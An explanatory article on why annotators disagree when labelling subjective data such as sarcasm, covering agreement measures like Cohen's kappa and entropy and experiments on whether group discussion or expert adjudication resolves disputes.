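# Why human annotators disagree on subjective labelling tasks such as sarcasm detection, and which disagreements can be resolved

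## What annotators are asked to do, and how disagreement is measured

Data annotation means labelling texts, images or other examples so that researchers can use them to train a computer model or test how well it performs. The people who assign the labels, called annotators, may be experts, students, or crowd workers who do small paid tasks online. Each example they label is called an item. For instance, annotators might be asked whether the product review "Lasted a whole week. Impressive." is sarcastic. One might answer yes, while another takes it as honest praise and answers no.

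Two annotators may disagree about whether a product review is sarcastic because the definition of sarcasm is unclear. One who counts any dry or teasing remark is more likely to label it sarcastic than one who requires the writer to mean the opposite of the words. Annotators who share a definition may still weigh conflicting evidence in the text differently, such as "impressive", which is praise, and "a whole week", which sounds like mockery. Context is also missing because the review does not name the product, and a week is a reasonable lifespan for cut flowers but not for a suitcase. Annotators also differ in how often they hear sarcasm. One may have friends who regularly talk this way, while the other rarely hears a compliment used as a complaint. Either of them may also have clicked the wrong button.

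All of these cases look the same in the data file, with one yes and one no, but they need different remedies. Naming the product would probably resolve the disagreement between two people who were guessing at it, but it wouldn't help two people who disagree about whether teasing counts as sarcasm.

### The majority vote and the gold label

Usually, several people label each item independently, and whoever runs the project then reduces their answers to one, most often by majority vote. If five annotators vote 3 to 2 for "sarcastic", the item enters the dataset as sarcastic, just as it would after a vote of 5 to 0. Researchers call the winning label the gold label, or the ground truth. A model that later answers "not sarcastic" on this item loses a point, although two of the five annotators gave the same answer.

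Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, describe how such labels are produced. The simplest method is to have a single expert label everything, but the labels then depend on that person's skill and biases. Most large language datasets instead used two or three experts per item, followed by adjudication to produce a single gold label. Because experts are expensive, researchers turned to crowd workers as datasets grew.

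Crowd workers did well in an early test. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, collected ten labels per item on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and compared them with existing expert labels on five language tasks. When workers rated the emotions in news headlines, at a cost of two dollars for 7,000 ratings, the average rating from about four workers matched the experts' ratings as well as a single expert's ratings matched those of the other experts.

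Majority voting works well when each item has one right label and annotators make mistakes independently. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. Statisticians have refined the idea since 1979, when Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how often each annotator confuses one label with another and uses those estimates to infer the true label from the votes. The basic model still assumes that each item has one true label, so it treats a dissenting vote as evidence about the annotator's reliability and never about the item.

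Suppose instead that three of the five annotators read the review as a joke about a suitcase and two read it as praise for flowers. More votes would measure more precisely how popular each reading is, but they would not help identify a single correct reading, because the split did not come from annotators making random errors about one.

### The case against a single truth

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, listed "one truth" as the first of seven myths about human annotation. Their evidence came from medical sentences in which workers had to choose the relation between two highlighted terms. One sentence stated that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and all the annotators chose "treats". Another said that when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Workers disagreed about this sentence,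 which implies that antibiotics treat typhus but can seem to state no clear relation when read quickly. The list of possible relations was the same for both sentences, so the wording probably caused the difference. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is "not noise but signal", and they proposed keeping the full vote counts for each sentence. They also used the counts to find careless workers, since someone who often disagrees with the majority and doesn't consistently agree with any other worker is probably doing the job badly.

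They also claimed that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and closest to consensus. The experiments do not support so strong a claim. A vague sentence about DDT shows that some items have more than one reasonable label, but not how common such items are.

Later work supports the narrower claim. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings and that noise alone could not explain it. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible answers and kept "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. The distinction is useful but hard to apply, since a slip and a considered minority view produce the same label.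 Plank lists telling them apart as an open challenge.

Majority voting has drawbacks even for someone who wants only one label per item. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase and go to different groups of annotators. Most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second do not. Majority voting then labels one sentence as hate speech and the other as harmless, so a model trained on the dataset learns from contradictory labels even if every annotator was consistent.

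*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) separates two meanings of "bias" that are easily confused. If the average label counts as the truth, an annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but it is a mistake to infer that the annotator is prejudiced. The annotator may belong to the community that the text is about and know more than the others, in which case the average could reflect the others' prejudice.

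These objections have changed research more than routine practice. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works and describes a shift towards models that predict the spread of human answers, or the answers of particular annotators. But *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, finds that the field still treats disagreement as technical noise. The review is thematic and plainly critical, so it does not show what share of projects treat disagreement this way.

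### Measuring agreement over a whole dataset

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. Suppose two people label 100 comments as follows.

| | Second annotator: sarcastic | Second annotator: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: sarcastic | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| First annotator: not sarcastic | 7 | 80 | 87 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

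They agree on 5 + 80 items, so raw agreement is 85%. But of the 20 comments in which at least one annotator saw sarcasm, both saw it in only 5. The other 80 agreements are on ordinary comments, which are so common that two people could agree on most of them without reading them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect if both annotators labelled at random, each at their own usual rate:

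kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The first annotator labels 13% of the items "sarcastic" and the second labels 12%. By chance, they would both choose "sarcastic" on 0.13 × 0.12 = 1.56% of the items and "not sarcastic" on 0.87 × 0.88 = 76.56%, for an expected agreement of 78.12%. Their observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. This means they achieved a little under a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

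Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Raw agreement is only 70%, compared with 85% in the sarcasm table, but kappa is slightly higher, at about 0.35, because the two categories are closer to equal in size. The paper also shows that if 95% of the items belong to one category, chance alone produces agreement on 90.5% of them, so two annotators who agree on 90% have done worse than chance.

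Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement, and it estimates chance disagreement from all the annotators' labels pooled together. It can handle any number of annotators, missing labels, and categories that are more or less similar to one another. For the table above, alpha is about 0.32, practically the same as kappa.

Kappa came into the study of language data from content analysis, a social science method in which trained readers sort texts into categories. Carletta recommended it in 1996, and it quickly became the standard measure. Researchers have often treated 0.67 as a threshold for acceptable data, though they have argued about where to set it. A single threshold is awkward for sarcasm because a high kappa is very hard to reach when most items fall into one category. Some of the gap between 0.31 and 0.67 may reflect the rarity of sarcasm in the sample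 rather than poor annotation.

Neither coefficient shows why annotators disagree. The 15 disputed comments in the table could all be ambiguous, or the disagreements could arise because one annotator counts teasing as sarcasm and another misses sarcasm when tired.

### Measuring the split on one item

For a single item, what matters is how evenly the votes divide. Entropy measures this. If a share *p* of the annotators chose one of two labels and the rest chose the other, the entropy is

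−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

with zero as the value for a unanimous vote. An even split gives 1, the maximum for two labels. With five annotators, a vote of 4 to 1 gives 0.72, and a vote of 3 to 2 gives 0.97. So a 3 to 2 majority, which is enough to fix a gold label, is almost as divided as a vote can be. Entropy is the same whichever label is ahead.

Five votes are a small sample, so their entropy score can look more precise than it is. If 80% of all possible annotators would call a comment sarcastic, a random five will still split 3 to 2, one way or the other, about a quarter of the time. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers in their medical task stabilised only at around 15 workers per sentence. Those workers chose from more than a dozen relations, and a yes-or-no question may need fewer people, but most datasets collect three to five labels per item or fewer.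 High entropy in such data is a reason to look at the item again, but it is weak evidence of how the wider population would divide.

### Agreement, correctness and whether a right answer exists

Agreement between annotators does not establish that their label is correct, or that a correct label exists. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses to the same event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Instructions can also produce agreement. Aroyo and Welty cite guidelines for a news dataset under which the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" expresses that she is located in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree, even though the sentence can clearly be read another way. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) point out in *From Disagreement to Understanding* that annotators may also agree on a label while understanding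 the text differently.

Some labelling questions clearly have a right answer. In one task, Snow and colleagues asked workers what "president" meant in a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The expert gold label was the head of a company. Nine out of ten workers correctly disagreed, so there is no reason to preserve the gold label as a valuable perspective.

Whether a sarcasm label has a right answer depends on which question the annotators are answering. Intended sarcasm is what the author means as sarcasm, while perceived sarcasm is what a member of the audience takes to be sarcasm. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, a 2019 paper that uses these terms, tested models on a collection of tweets that had each been labelled by three people other than the author. The most common label became final, so the labels record perceived sarcasm regardless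 of what the author meant.

Authors' and readers' labels can differ widely. *iSarcasm* (2019) collected tweets labelled by their own authors, and three other people also labelled every tweet in the test set. Their majority vote missed 26 of the 87 tweets that the authors had meant sarcastically, and 50 of the 111 tweets it labelled sarcastic were not meant that way. If the question is what the author intended, all 76 mismatches are errors, and would be even if the votes had been unanimous. If the question is how the tweets come across, the authors' labels don't show that the readers were wrong. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) introduced a dataset with both kinds of label for the same responses, so researchers can choose their question before choosing which labels to use.

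A question about what the writer intended has an answer even when no annotator can work it out, since the person who wrote "Impressive" presumably knew whether it was praise, but a question about perception may have no single answer, only a share of readers who hear sarcasm. Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons why a ground truth may be absent. The task may leave something unspecified, or reasonable people who fully understand it may still hold different opinions. In the first case, clarifying the task, for instance by deciding whether teasing counts, may produce a right answer. In the second, there is nothing left to clarify. Annotators can still talk until they all choose the same label, but this resolves the dispute only in the sense that nobody dissents any more.

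## Which disputes discussion settles: the main experiment

Annotators who disagree rarely get to talk, because most projects collect their labels separately and combine them by vote. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had crowd workers label short texts alone, discuss the ones they had labelled differently, and then label them again. Earlier experiments had mostly tested whether discussion brings workers closer to a known right answer. This one also examined which disputes end in agreement.

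### Two tasks and four stages

The 316 workers lived in the United States and took part through Mechanical Turk. One task was to decide whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. The reviews came from a collection that Filatova (2012), in *Irony and Sarcasm*, had built with crowd workers. Filatova gathered whole reviews, both sarcastic and ordinary, because a sarcastic sentence is often impossible to recognise without its context. Schaekermann and colleagues used the 40 shortest reviews on which Filatova's five voters had split 3 to 2.

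The other task was relation extraction, which here meant deciding whether a sentence states that a person lived or died in a place. The 40 sentences came from *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), an earlier experiment on argument among crowd workers. Official labelling rules determine the right answer for 25 of them. Workers saw a written definition of the relation beside every sentence. The paper mentions no such definition for the sarcasm task, and some workers complained about not having one.

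The experiment ran in four stages that began an hour apart. In the first, each worker labelled ten items alone, highlighted the words that supported each label, and predicted whether other people would agree. Anyone who expected half or more of them to disagree also gave reasons, choosing as many as they liked from six:

- **Unclear definition** ("fuzzy definition" in the paper): other people may define sarcasm, or the relation, differently.
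- **Missing context:** the text is ambiguous because it leaves out something such as the identity of the product.
- **Contradictory evidence:** some features of the text point to one label and some to the other.
- **Important details:** the text contains something that people could easily overlook.
- **Expertise needed:** a more experienced person might see something that the worker can't.
- **Subjective case:** the answer depends heavily on personal preferences and taste.

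Workers could also write in a reason of their own.

The software then put workers into groups of three, each with exactly one dissenter. In the second stage, the groups discussed their disputed items in a text chat under pseudonyms, and every member had to explain their label. In the third, they returned to comment again, then each worker privately chose a final answer and again picked the reasons for the disagreement. The final answer could be either label or "irresolvable", which the researchers added so that nobody had to fake agreement. In the last stage, the members saw one another's final answers and wrote briefly about why they had or hadn't agreed.

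The researchers counted a dispute as resolved only if every member of the group finally chose the same one of the two original labels. If all three workers chose "irresolvable", the dispute counted as unresolved.

Some workers left between stages. The researchers discarded 110 of the 418 groups, mostly because nobody remained to argue one of the two sides, and analysed the other 308. Of these, 206 still had two workers against one, and 102 had one against one because a member of the majority had left.

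### Why workers thought they disagreed

Workers gave different reasons for the two tasks, and different reasons before and after the discussion.

| Source of disagreement | Sarcasm, before | Sarcasm, after | Relation, before | Relation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear definition | not reported | 43% | not reported | 28% |
| Contradictory evidence | 43% | 23% | 18% | 11% |
| Missing context | 4% | 4% | 49% | 24% |

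The paper reports percentages only for sources on which the two tasks differed significantly, so there is no earlier figure for unclear definitions to compare with the 43%. The sarcasm columns therefore can't show that workers first blamed the text and then discovered, once they started talking, that they meant different things by "sarcastic", though this may well have happened. For example, two people arguing over whether "Impressive" is praise could discover that both hear it as teasing but only one counts teasing as sarcasm.

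The columns also describe different people. Before the discussion, only workers who expected disagreement gave reasons. Afterwards, everyone in a disputing group did, including those who had been sure others would agree with them. So the fall from 43% to 23% does not mean that discussion resolved half of the contradictions.

Missing context stayed at 4% for sarcasm, although the researchers had picked the shortest reviews. Workers seldom blamed it, but some may not have noticed that they were guessing what the product was. In the relation task, almost half of the workers who expected disagreement blamed missing context, even though their instructions told them not to guess at anything the sentence left out.

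Workers were poor at predicting which items would divide people. Their score was the average of the share of divisive items and the share of uncontroversial items they identified correctly, so guessing would score about 50%. Workers scored 61% in the relation task and no better than chance on sarcasm. Fewer than 1% predicted that most people would disagree with them. Predictions of disagreement were right more often than predictions of agreement, but for sarcasm this takes no skill. Seven of the ten reviews in this test split people roughly evenly, so random predictions of disagreement would have been right about 70% of the time. Asking annotators which reviews need discussion would therefore be of little help to a project.

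### What predicted agreement

To find out which disputes ended in agreement, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how several factors together change the odds of an outcome. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4. The model has the form

log(odds of resolution) = baseline + sum of (coefficient × value of each factor)

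A negative coefficient lowers the odds, multiplying them by *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the coefficient.

Each source of disagreement is measured as the share of group members who chose it after the discussion. "Subjective case" has a coefficient of −2.16, so if one member of three chooses it, the log-odds of agreement change by a third of that, −0.72, which multiplies the odds by 0.49. A group that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of agreeing then has a chance of 0.49 / 1.49, or about 33%. If all three choose it, the chance is about 10%.

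The table starts from an assumed 50% and changes one factor at a time. Schaekermann and colleagues published neither the model's baseline nor the overall share of disputes that groups resolved, so readers can't calculate the actual chances from the paper. If the starting point were 80%, the same calculation would give 66% and 32%.

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Chance of resolution, from an assumed 50% |
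|---|---|---|---|
| All members choose "subjective case" | −2.16 | 0.12 | 10% |
| All members choose "contradictory evidence" | −1.48 | 0.23 | 19% |
| All members choose "unclear definition" | −1.45 | 0.23 | 19% |
| Members write equally much, instead of one writing almost everything | −1.49 | 0.23 | 18% |
| Two against one, instead of one against one | −0.67 | 0.51 | 34% |
| Sarcasm task, instead of relation task (not significant) | +0.61 | 1.84 | 65% |

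These estimates are rough. The standard error for "subjective case" is 0.83, so the 10% could plausibly be anything from 2% to 37%. Its coefficient is larger than those for unclear definitions and contradictory evidence, but the standard errors are too large to say that subjective cases are harder to settle than the other two.

A stepwise procedure dropped missing context from this model, along with important details and the need for expertise. The procedure keeps a factor only if it improves the fit enough to justify a more complicated model. This is only weak evidence that missing context makes no difference, because just 4% of sarcasm workers chose it, so the data could hardly have shown an effect on sarcasm disputes. The procedure also makes the remaining factors look more certain than they are, because the same data are used to select and test them.

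*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines whether physicians evaluating medical AI disagree in the first place. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, but together they explained only about 3% of the variation. Genuine medical ambiguity had no effect (odds ratio 1.01). Missing context could start disputes without making them especially hard to resolve, which would fit both results, although doctors' evaluations are very different from product reviews.

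Lack of instructions appears only in workers' comments, not on the list of sources or as a factor in the model. One worker said that the group had looked up the definition of "lived in" and "That made the answer clear", while workers in the sarcasm task named the lack of instruction as an obstacle. The comments are plausible, but no group labelled reviews with a definition of sarcasm on the screen, and no group labelled relations without definitions of the relations. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having a definition from the effects of the tasks' other differences.

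The coefficient for the sarcasm task is positive (0.61), which suggests that sarcasm disputes were slightly easier to settle when groups chose the same sources of disagreement. But sarcasm workers chose unclear definitions and contradictory evidence more often. At the rates in the first table, those two sources would offset about 0.4 of the 0.61, so disputes in one task would be nearly as easy to settle overall as in the other.

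### Explanations that workers gave after the argument

Workers chose the sources of disagreement used in the model at the end of the discussion, just after submitting their final answers. They hadn't yet seen what the others had chosen, but they had read two rounds of comments and could usually tell whether anyone was changing their mind. Someone who has spent half an hour failing to persuade two strangers, and has just clicked "irresolvable", has a good reason to call the case subjective. If the others had been persuaded, the same person might have decided that the others had missed a detail. The link between "subjective case" and failure probably exists partly because failing to agree led workers to choose that explanation.

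Using the reasons workers gave before the discussion would have avoided the problem, but those exist only for workers who expected disagreement. The coefficients show how workers explained disputes after the disputes had gone well or badly. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could tell in advance which disputes could be resolved.

The finding about equal contributions has a similar weakness. The factor is the quietest member's word count divided by the most talkative member's, and disputes with more equal word counts were harder to settle. The researchers found this surprising, since people usually think balanced discussion is good. But when a worker writes "oh, I missed that" and switches, the dispute is resolved with unequal word counts, whereas two people who never change their minds both keep writing.

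The number of items is also small. In a first run, up to three groups discussed each of the 40 items per task. The researchers then had up to 16 groups discuss each of the ten most ambiguous items per task, and used this second run to study resolution. The regression therefore rests on about ten reviews and ten sentences. Many groups discussing the same review are not independent evidence about sarcasm in general, and the paper does not list the item discussed among its factors. One odd review that led many groups to choose "contradictory evidence" and give up could account for much of that coefficient.

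In their comments, several workers described overlooked evidence or mistaken assumptions, and one wrote, "After rereading, I realize the whole review is a joke". Others said discussion got nowhere because "it depends on how people view sarcasm". Someone else's comment can help a worker notice a misreading, but it may not settle a disagreement about what counts as sarcasm.

### Persuasion or giving in

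A group can reach agreement because a good argument persuaded someone or because someone got tired of being the only one who disagreed. The researchers guarded against the second by keeping members anonymous, having them choose their final answers privately, and offering "irresolvable" as an option so that they didn't have to agree.

The payments, by contrast, encouraged agreement. Workers earned a dollar for each stage and two more for finishing all four. The researchers also offered 50 cents for every disputed item on which all members of a group chose the correct expert answer, which could be "irresolvable". With up to ten disputed items, these bonuses could nearly double the six dollars a worker earned for the session. Few items had an expert answer, so the researchers ended up paying the bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two labels. Workers presumably did not know that beforehand,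 but even under the announced rule, a worker who chose the correct answer earned no bonus unless the rest of the group chose it too.

To check for groupthink, in which members follow the majority, the researchers looked at 136 disputes that had started two against one. The number that ended with everyone choosing the majority's label did not differ significantly from the number that ended any other way, so the researchers concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink. The reported statistic fits a split of 73 to 63 but doesn't show which outcome was more common.

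"Any other way" combines groups that stayed divided with groups in which the lone dissenter won the others over. Suppose that 73 groups adopted the majority's label, 63 stayed divided, and no dissenter persuaded anyone. The test would give the same result, even though every group that reached agreement had sided with the majority. A useful test would leave out the unresolved disputes and measure how often the dissenter won the rest.

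Groups split two against one can be expected to agree less often than pairs even without any group dynamics, so their lower rate of agreement doesn't show that dissenters stood firm either. Suppose every worker has a 30% chance of switching labels, whatever anyone else does, and nobody chooses "irresolvable". A pair agrees if exactly one of them switches, which happens 42% of the time. A group of three agrees if only the dissenter switches, or if both of the others switch and the dissenter doesn't, which together happen 21% of the time. The chance for three people is half the chance for two at any rate of switching. The researchers suggest that three people find it harder to coordinate, which may also be true.

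### When agreement was correct

Nobody could score the sarcasm labels, because the reviews had no known answers. Everything the experiment found about correctness comes from the relation task.

The researchers fitted a second regression to see what predicted agreement on the right answer, using only the resolved disputes for which they knew that answer. Here missing context did matter, with a coefficient of +2.91. The coefficients for "expertise needed" and equal contribution were −3.89 and −3.43. Starting again from an assumed 50%, one member in three choosing missing context raises the chance of a correct resolution to about 73%, and one in three choosing "expertise needed" lowers it to about 21%. All three results only just reach significance, and the true effects could be very different in size.

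The result for missing context makes sense in a task with rules about what a reader may infer. Once workers notice that they are arguing about something the sentence leaves out, they can check whether the definition lets them infer it. Sarcasm workers had no such rule to check, so the +2.91 shouldn't be applied to sarcasm.

Discussion also made individual workers more accurate. The researchers compared workers who had held a discussion with two smaller groups. In one, 24 workers labelled the items a second time. In the other, 26 workers saw who agreed and disagreed with them before relabelling, but couldn't discuss it. On the 25 sentences with known answers, the workers who had held a discussion scored significantly higher than both smaller groups and higher than workers' original answers. Neither smaller group improved detectably on the original answers.

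So the improvement probably came from the discussion, not from a second look or from seeing the vote. This doesn't rule out conformity. Following the majority makes a worker less accurate when the majority is wrong, so the 26 workers who saw the vote could have followed it quite often without their average score rising. The scoring also left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", so a worker who gave up on the hardest sentences would look more accurate without getting any more of them right.

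### Written arguments and live debate

Other experiments have found that exchanging arguments improves accuracy, though on questions with a known answer. In one by Drapeau and colleagues, each worker judged whether a sentence showed that someone had lived in a place and wrote a justification. The worker then read a stored argument for the opposite answer and decided whether to switch, without ever talking to another worker. The rules were detailed, specifying for example that holding national office in a country counts as living there but working in a place does not.

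One sentence mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state". A careful worker argued that a man with a secretary of state must be the president, so the rule about national office applied. A less careful worker wrote only "He was president", which is true but not stated in the sentence. Another worker can check the first argument against the text and the rules.

Workers who only answered the questions were right 59% of the time, compared with 71% for those who also wrote justifications and read counterarguments. The second group had already reached 66% before reading any counterarguments, so seven of the 12 points came from having to write down a reason, or possibly from less careful workers dropping out when asked to write. Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation.

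The same experiments show that persuasion and accuracy can be only loosely connected. In an early version, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong one after reading a good argument. In a later test, workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one by the researchers. The researchers' arguments were better written, but workers who switched after reading them were no more likely to end up with the right answer than those who switched after reading another worker's.

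Drapeau and colleagues therefore selected workers who wrote more complex justifications, expecting them to be better at judging other people's justifications too. With these workers, the complete system reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for simple majority voting and 64% for a method descended from Dawid and Skene's at the same cost. The majority was wrong on roughly four sentences in ten. Collecting more votes on those sentences only confirmed the mistake, but a good argument from one person could correct it.

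In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) replaced the stored arguments with live conversation. They paired workers who disagreed, let them debate in a chat window, and then paired them with new partners, so that a minority view could spread if its holders kept persuading their partners. They also trained workers beforehand to recognise a good justification. On sentences much like those in MicroTalk, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for workers who read a single stored counterargument. Each discussion took about 225 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for reading and reconsidering. The comparison was small, with 38 workers in one condition and 12 in the other. Selecting workers by the complexity of their writing, as MicroTalk had done, didn't help in Cicero.

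Their second task was a word puzzle based on the game Codenames. Players must find the word that is related to at least one positive clue and to none of the negative ones. For example, the positive clues might be "suit" and "tie", the negative clues "corporation" and "speed", and the choices "business", "card" and "knot". A player may favor "knot", because people tie knots, until somebody points out that a knot is also a unit of speed. "Business" is related to "corporation", so the answer is "card". Discussion raised the accuracy of 12 workers on seven such puzzles from 66.7% to 98.8%.

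That is about as well as discussion can do, because the puzzles suit it so well. Chen and colleagues wrote each one to have a single best answer, and experts who tested them accepted the arguments against every alternative. Someone who hasn't thought of the other meaning of "knot" needs to hear it only once. Some sarcasm disputes are similar, because a reader has missed the line that shows the writer is joking. But another reader may have seen every line and still think that mild teasing isn't sarcasm, and in that case there is no missed detail to point out.

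Chen and colleagues also read the transcripts to find out why workers changed their answers. In the sentence task, workers made 79% of the changes because an argument convinced them, 18% because they learned something about the rules, and 3% because they agreed on what a term in the question meant. However, it isn't always possible to tell from a transcript whether someone who types "ok, you're right" means it. Workers who had held discussions later scored 73.9% on new questions, against 66.7% for those who had exchanged no arguments, but the difference was not significant.

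### Adjudication among medical experts

In medicine, experts often settle disputed readings of scans and recordings by adjudication, reviewing the case together until they agree or run out of rounds. Some of these disputes are about things that are hard to see. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, studied the grading of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease whose signs include tiny bulges and bleeds in the retina's blood vessels. Group discussion was better than a majority vote at finding cases of disease. In a discussion, an expert who is the only one to notice a tiny bleed can point it out to the others, who would otherwise outvote that expert.

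*Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* found that four panels that discussed images through an online tool agreed closely with an established adjudication procedure, with weighted kappas between 0.92 and 0.96 (the weighting treats a near miss as less serious than a large error). If agreement came mainly from pressure within a group, different panels should have settled on different grades for the same eye more often. Panels that used a checklist of visual features needed fewer rounds to agree. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) found that ten eye care professionals who were not specialists understood the correct diagnoses better after reading experts' discussions than after only being told which of their answers were wrong. These readers were not on the panels and were under no pressure to agree, so they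 must have learned something from the arguments themselves.

Disputes over sleep recordings have proved harder to settle. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) divided 36 sleep technologists into panels of three. Each panel labelled every 30-second window of one patient's night as wakefulness, rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep or one of three other stages. All three experts initially agreed on 56% of the 10,349 windows and disputed the other 4,543. After each member had reviewed the disputed windows once, 37% of the disputes remained, and full agreement had risen to 84% of all windows.

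The technologists worked online, one after another and under pseudonyms. The team had first tried meetings in person, but the members who were most dominant or seemed most expert sometimes swayed the rest. On average, adjudication significantly reduced the share of the night classified as REM sleep, and in one case it did so by 7.5%. Doctors use that share in diagnosing and treating several disorders.

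Unlike the sarcasm workers, the experts had detailed written rules, 36 in all, which the researchers had drawn from the field's guidelines. One rule, for example, classifies a window as REM sleep if it shows rapid eye movements, low muscle tone in the chin and a certain pattern of brain waves. Experts had to cite at least one rule for each decision during the review. In most of the disputes that remained unresolved, some panel members cited a feature and others didn't. Such a difference over slow waves multiplied the odds that a dispute would remain unresolved by about 167, compared with 1.8 for a difference in work experience.

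The figure of 167 exaggerates the importance of the feature, for much the same reason that the sarcasm workers' explanations are hard to trust. Each rule leads to a particular sleep stage, so experts who finish with different stages will usually have cited different rules, and therefore different features. The general pattern is still believable, because a rule about which stage slow waves indicate doesn't help two experts who can't agree whether the same 30 seconds contain any.

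## Unclear category definitions and missing instructions

The sleep technologists had 36 written rules, while the workers who labelled product reviews had only the word "sarcastic" and each had to decide alone what it covered.

Two careful annotators can disagree about a tweet because they define sarcasm differently. In one tweet from *iSarcasm*, the writer joked that staring into the fridge without ever deciding what to eat is "a cool way to diet". Suppose one annotator calls any remark sarcastic if it means the opposite of what it says, and another does so only if it also mocks somebody. Both understand that the writer isn't recommending the diet or attacking anyone, but the first labels the tweet sarcastic and the second doesn't. Neither has made a mistake, and both would probably give the same answer next week.

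The same two people would agree about most other tweets. They would both say that an ordinary remark about the weather is not sarcastic, and that a tweet thanking a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing is, once they knew that the writer had berated the person tweeting. People can therefore use the word "sarcastic" for years without discovering that they mean different things by it. This may be partly why workers in the main experiment could not predict which reviews people would disagree about.

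### How many cases depend on the definition

The *iSarcasm* collection gives a rough idea of how many remarks fall between two such boundaries. It contains 777 tweets that their writers called sarcastic. A trained linguist sorted them into six categories of ironic speech that Leggitt and Gibbs defined in 2000.

| Category | Description | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Contradicts the facts and criticises an addressee | 324 |
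| Irony | Contradicts the facts without obviously criticising an addressee | 245 |
| Satire | Seems to support an addressee but mocks them | 82 |
| Overstatement | Describes the facts in obviously exaggerated terms | 64 |
| Rhetorical question | Asks a question whose implied answer obviously contradicts the facts | 50 |
| Understatement | Plays down the facts | 12 |

The linguist classed the fridge tweet as irony. An annotator who accepts only the first category would call 324 of the 777 tweets (42%) sarcastic, while one who also accepts irony would call 569 (73%) sarcastic.

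A difference of this size can produce a mediocre kappa even if nobody makes an error. The collection has 4,484 tweets, most of them not meant sarcastically. If one annotator labels all 777 as sarcastic and another labels only the 324, they disagree about 453 tweets. They agree on about 90% of the collection, but chance alone would produce about 78% agreement, so kappa is only 0.54. Real annotators would probably agree less, because the linguist could read each author's explanation of the joke and annotators usually can't.

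Three outside annotators labelled the test portion of the collection, with kappas of 0.36 to 0.39 between them. Agreement was low even though the researchers had recruited people of the same gender and from the same country, hoping to limit differences in how they defined sarcasm. Missing context probably also contributed to the disagreement.

Specialists haven't settled the boundary between sarcasm and irony either. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023), a review of how people evaluate computer-generated humour, irony and sarcasm, notes that traditional definitions usually treat sarcasm as one kind of irony, but people increasingly call any verbal irony sarcasm. The review recommends treating the two as the same thing, and finds that recent papers on generating sarcasm do not systematically discuss how they distinguish it from irony. An annotator can therefore justify rejecting the fridge tweet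 by the traditional definitions or accepting it by current usage.

### Different concepts and different thresholds

The two readers of the fridge tweet disagree about what sarcasm is. Other annotators agree on the definition but give different labels because they require different amounts of evidence. Two annotators may both think of sarcasm as hidden mockery, but one labels a review sarcastic on a suspicion while the other does so only when the signs are unmistakable.

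If reviews were scored from 0 to 10 for how strongly they hint at mockery, one annotator might label them sarcastic from 4 upwards and another from 7 upwards. They would disagree only on reviews scoring at least 4 but below 7, and the lenient annotator would always be the one who says yes.

When annotators have different concepts of sarcasm, each can accept tweets that the other rejects. Another tweet in *iSarcasm* asks someone whether all their drivers take a course on how to tailgate. It has a clear target but, because it is a question, doesn't state the opposite of anything. An annotator who requires a target but not a reversed statement would accept this tweet and reject the one about the fridge, while an annotator with the opposite requirements would do the reverse.

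Counting which annotator said yes in each dispute can help explain why two annotators disagree. If each often sees sarcasm where the other doesn't, different thresholds can't fully explain the disputes. If the same annotator says yes in nearly all of them, the two may have different thresholds, or one may have a broader concept of sarcasm that includes everything in the other's. Someone has to ask the annotators to find out which.

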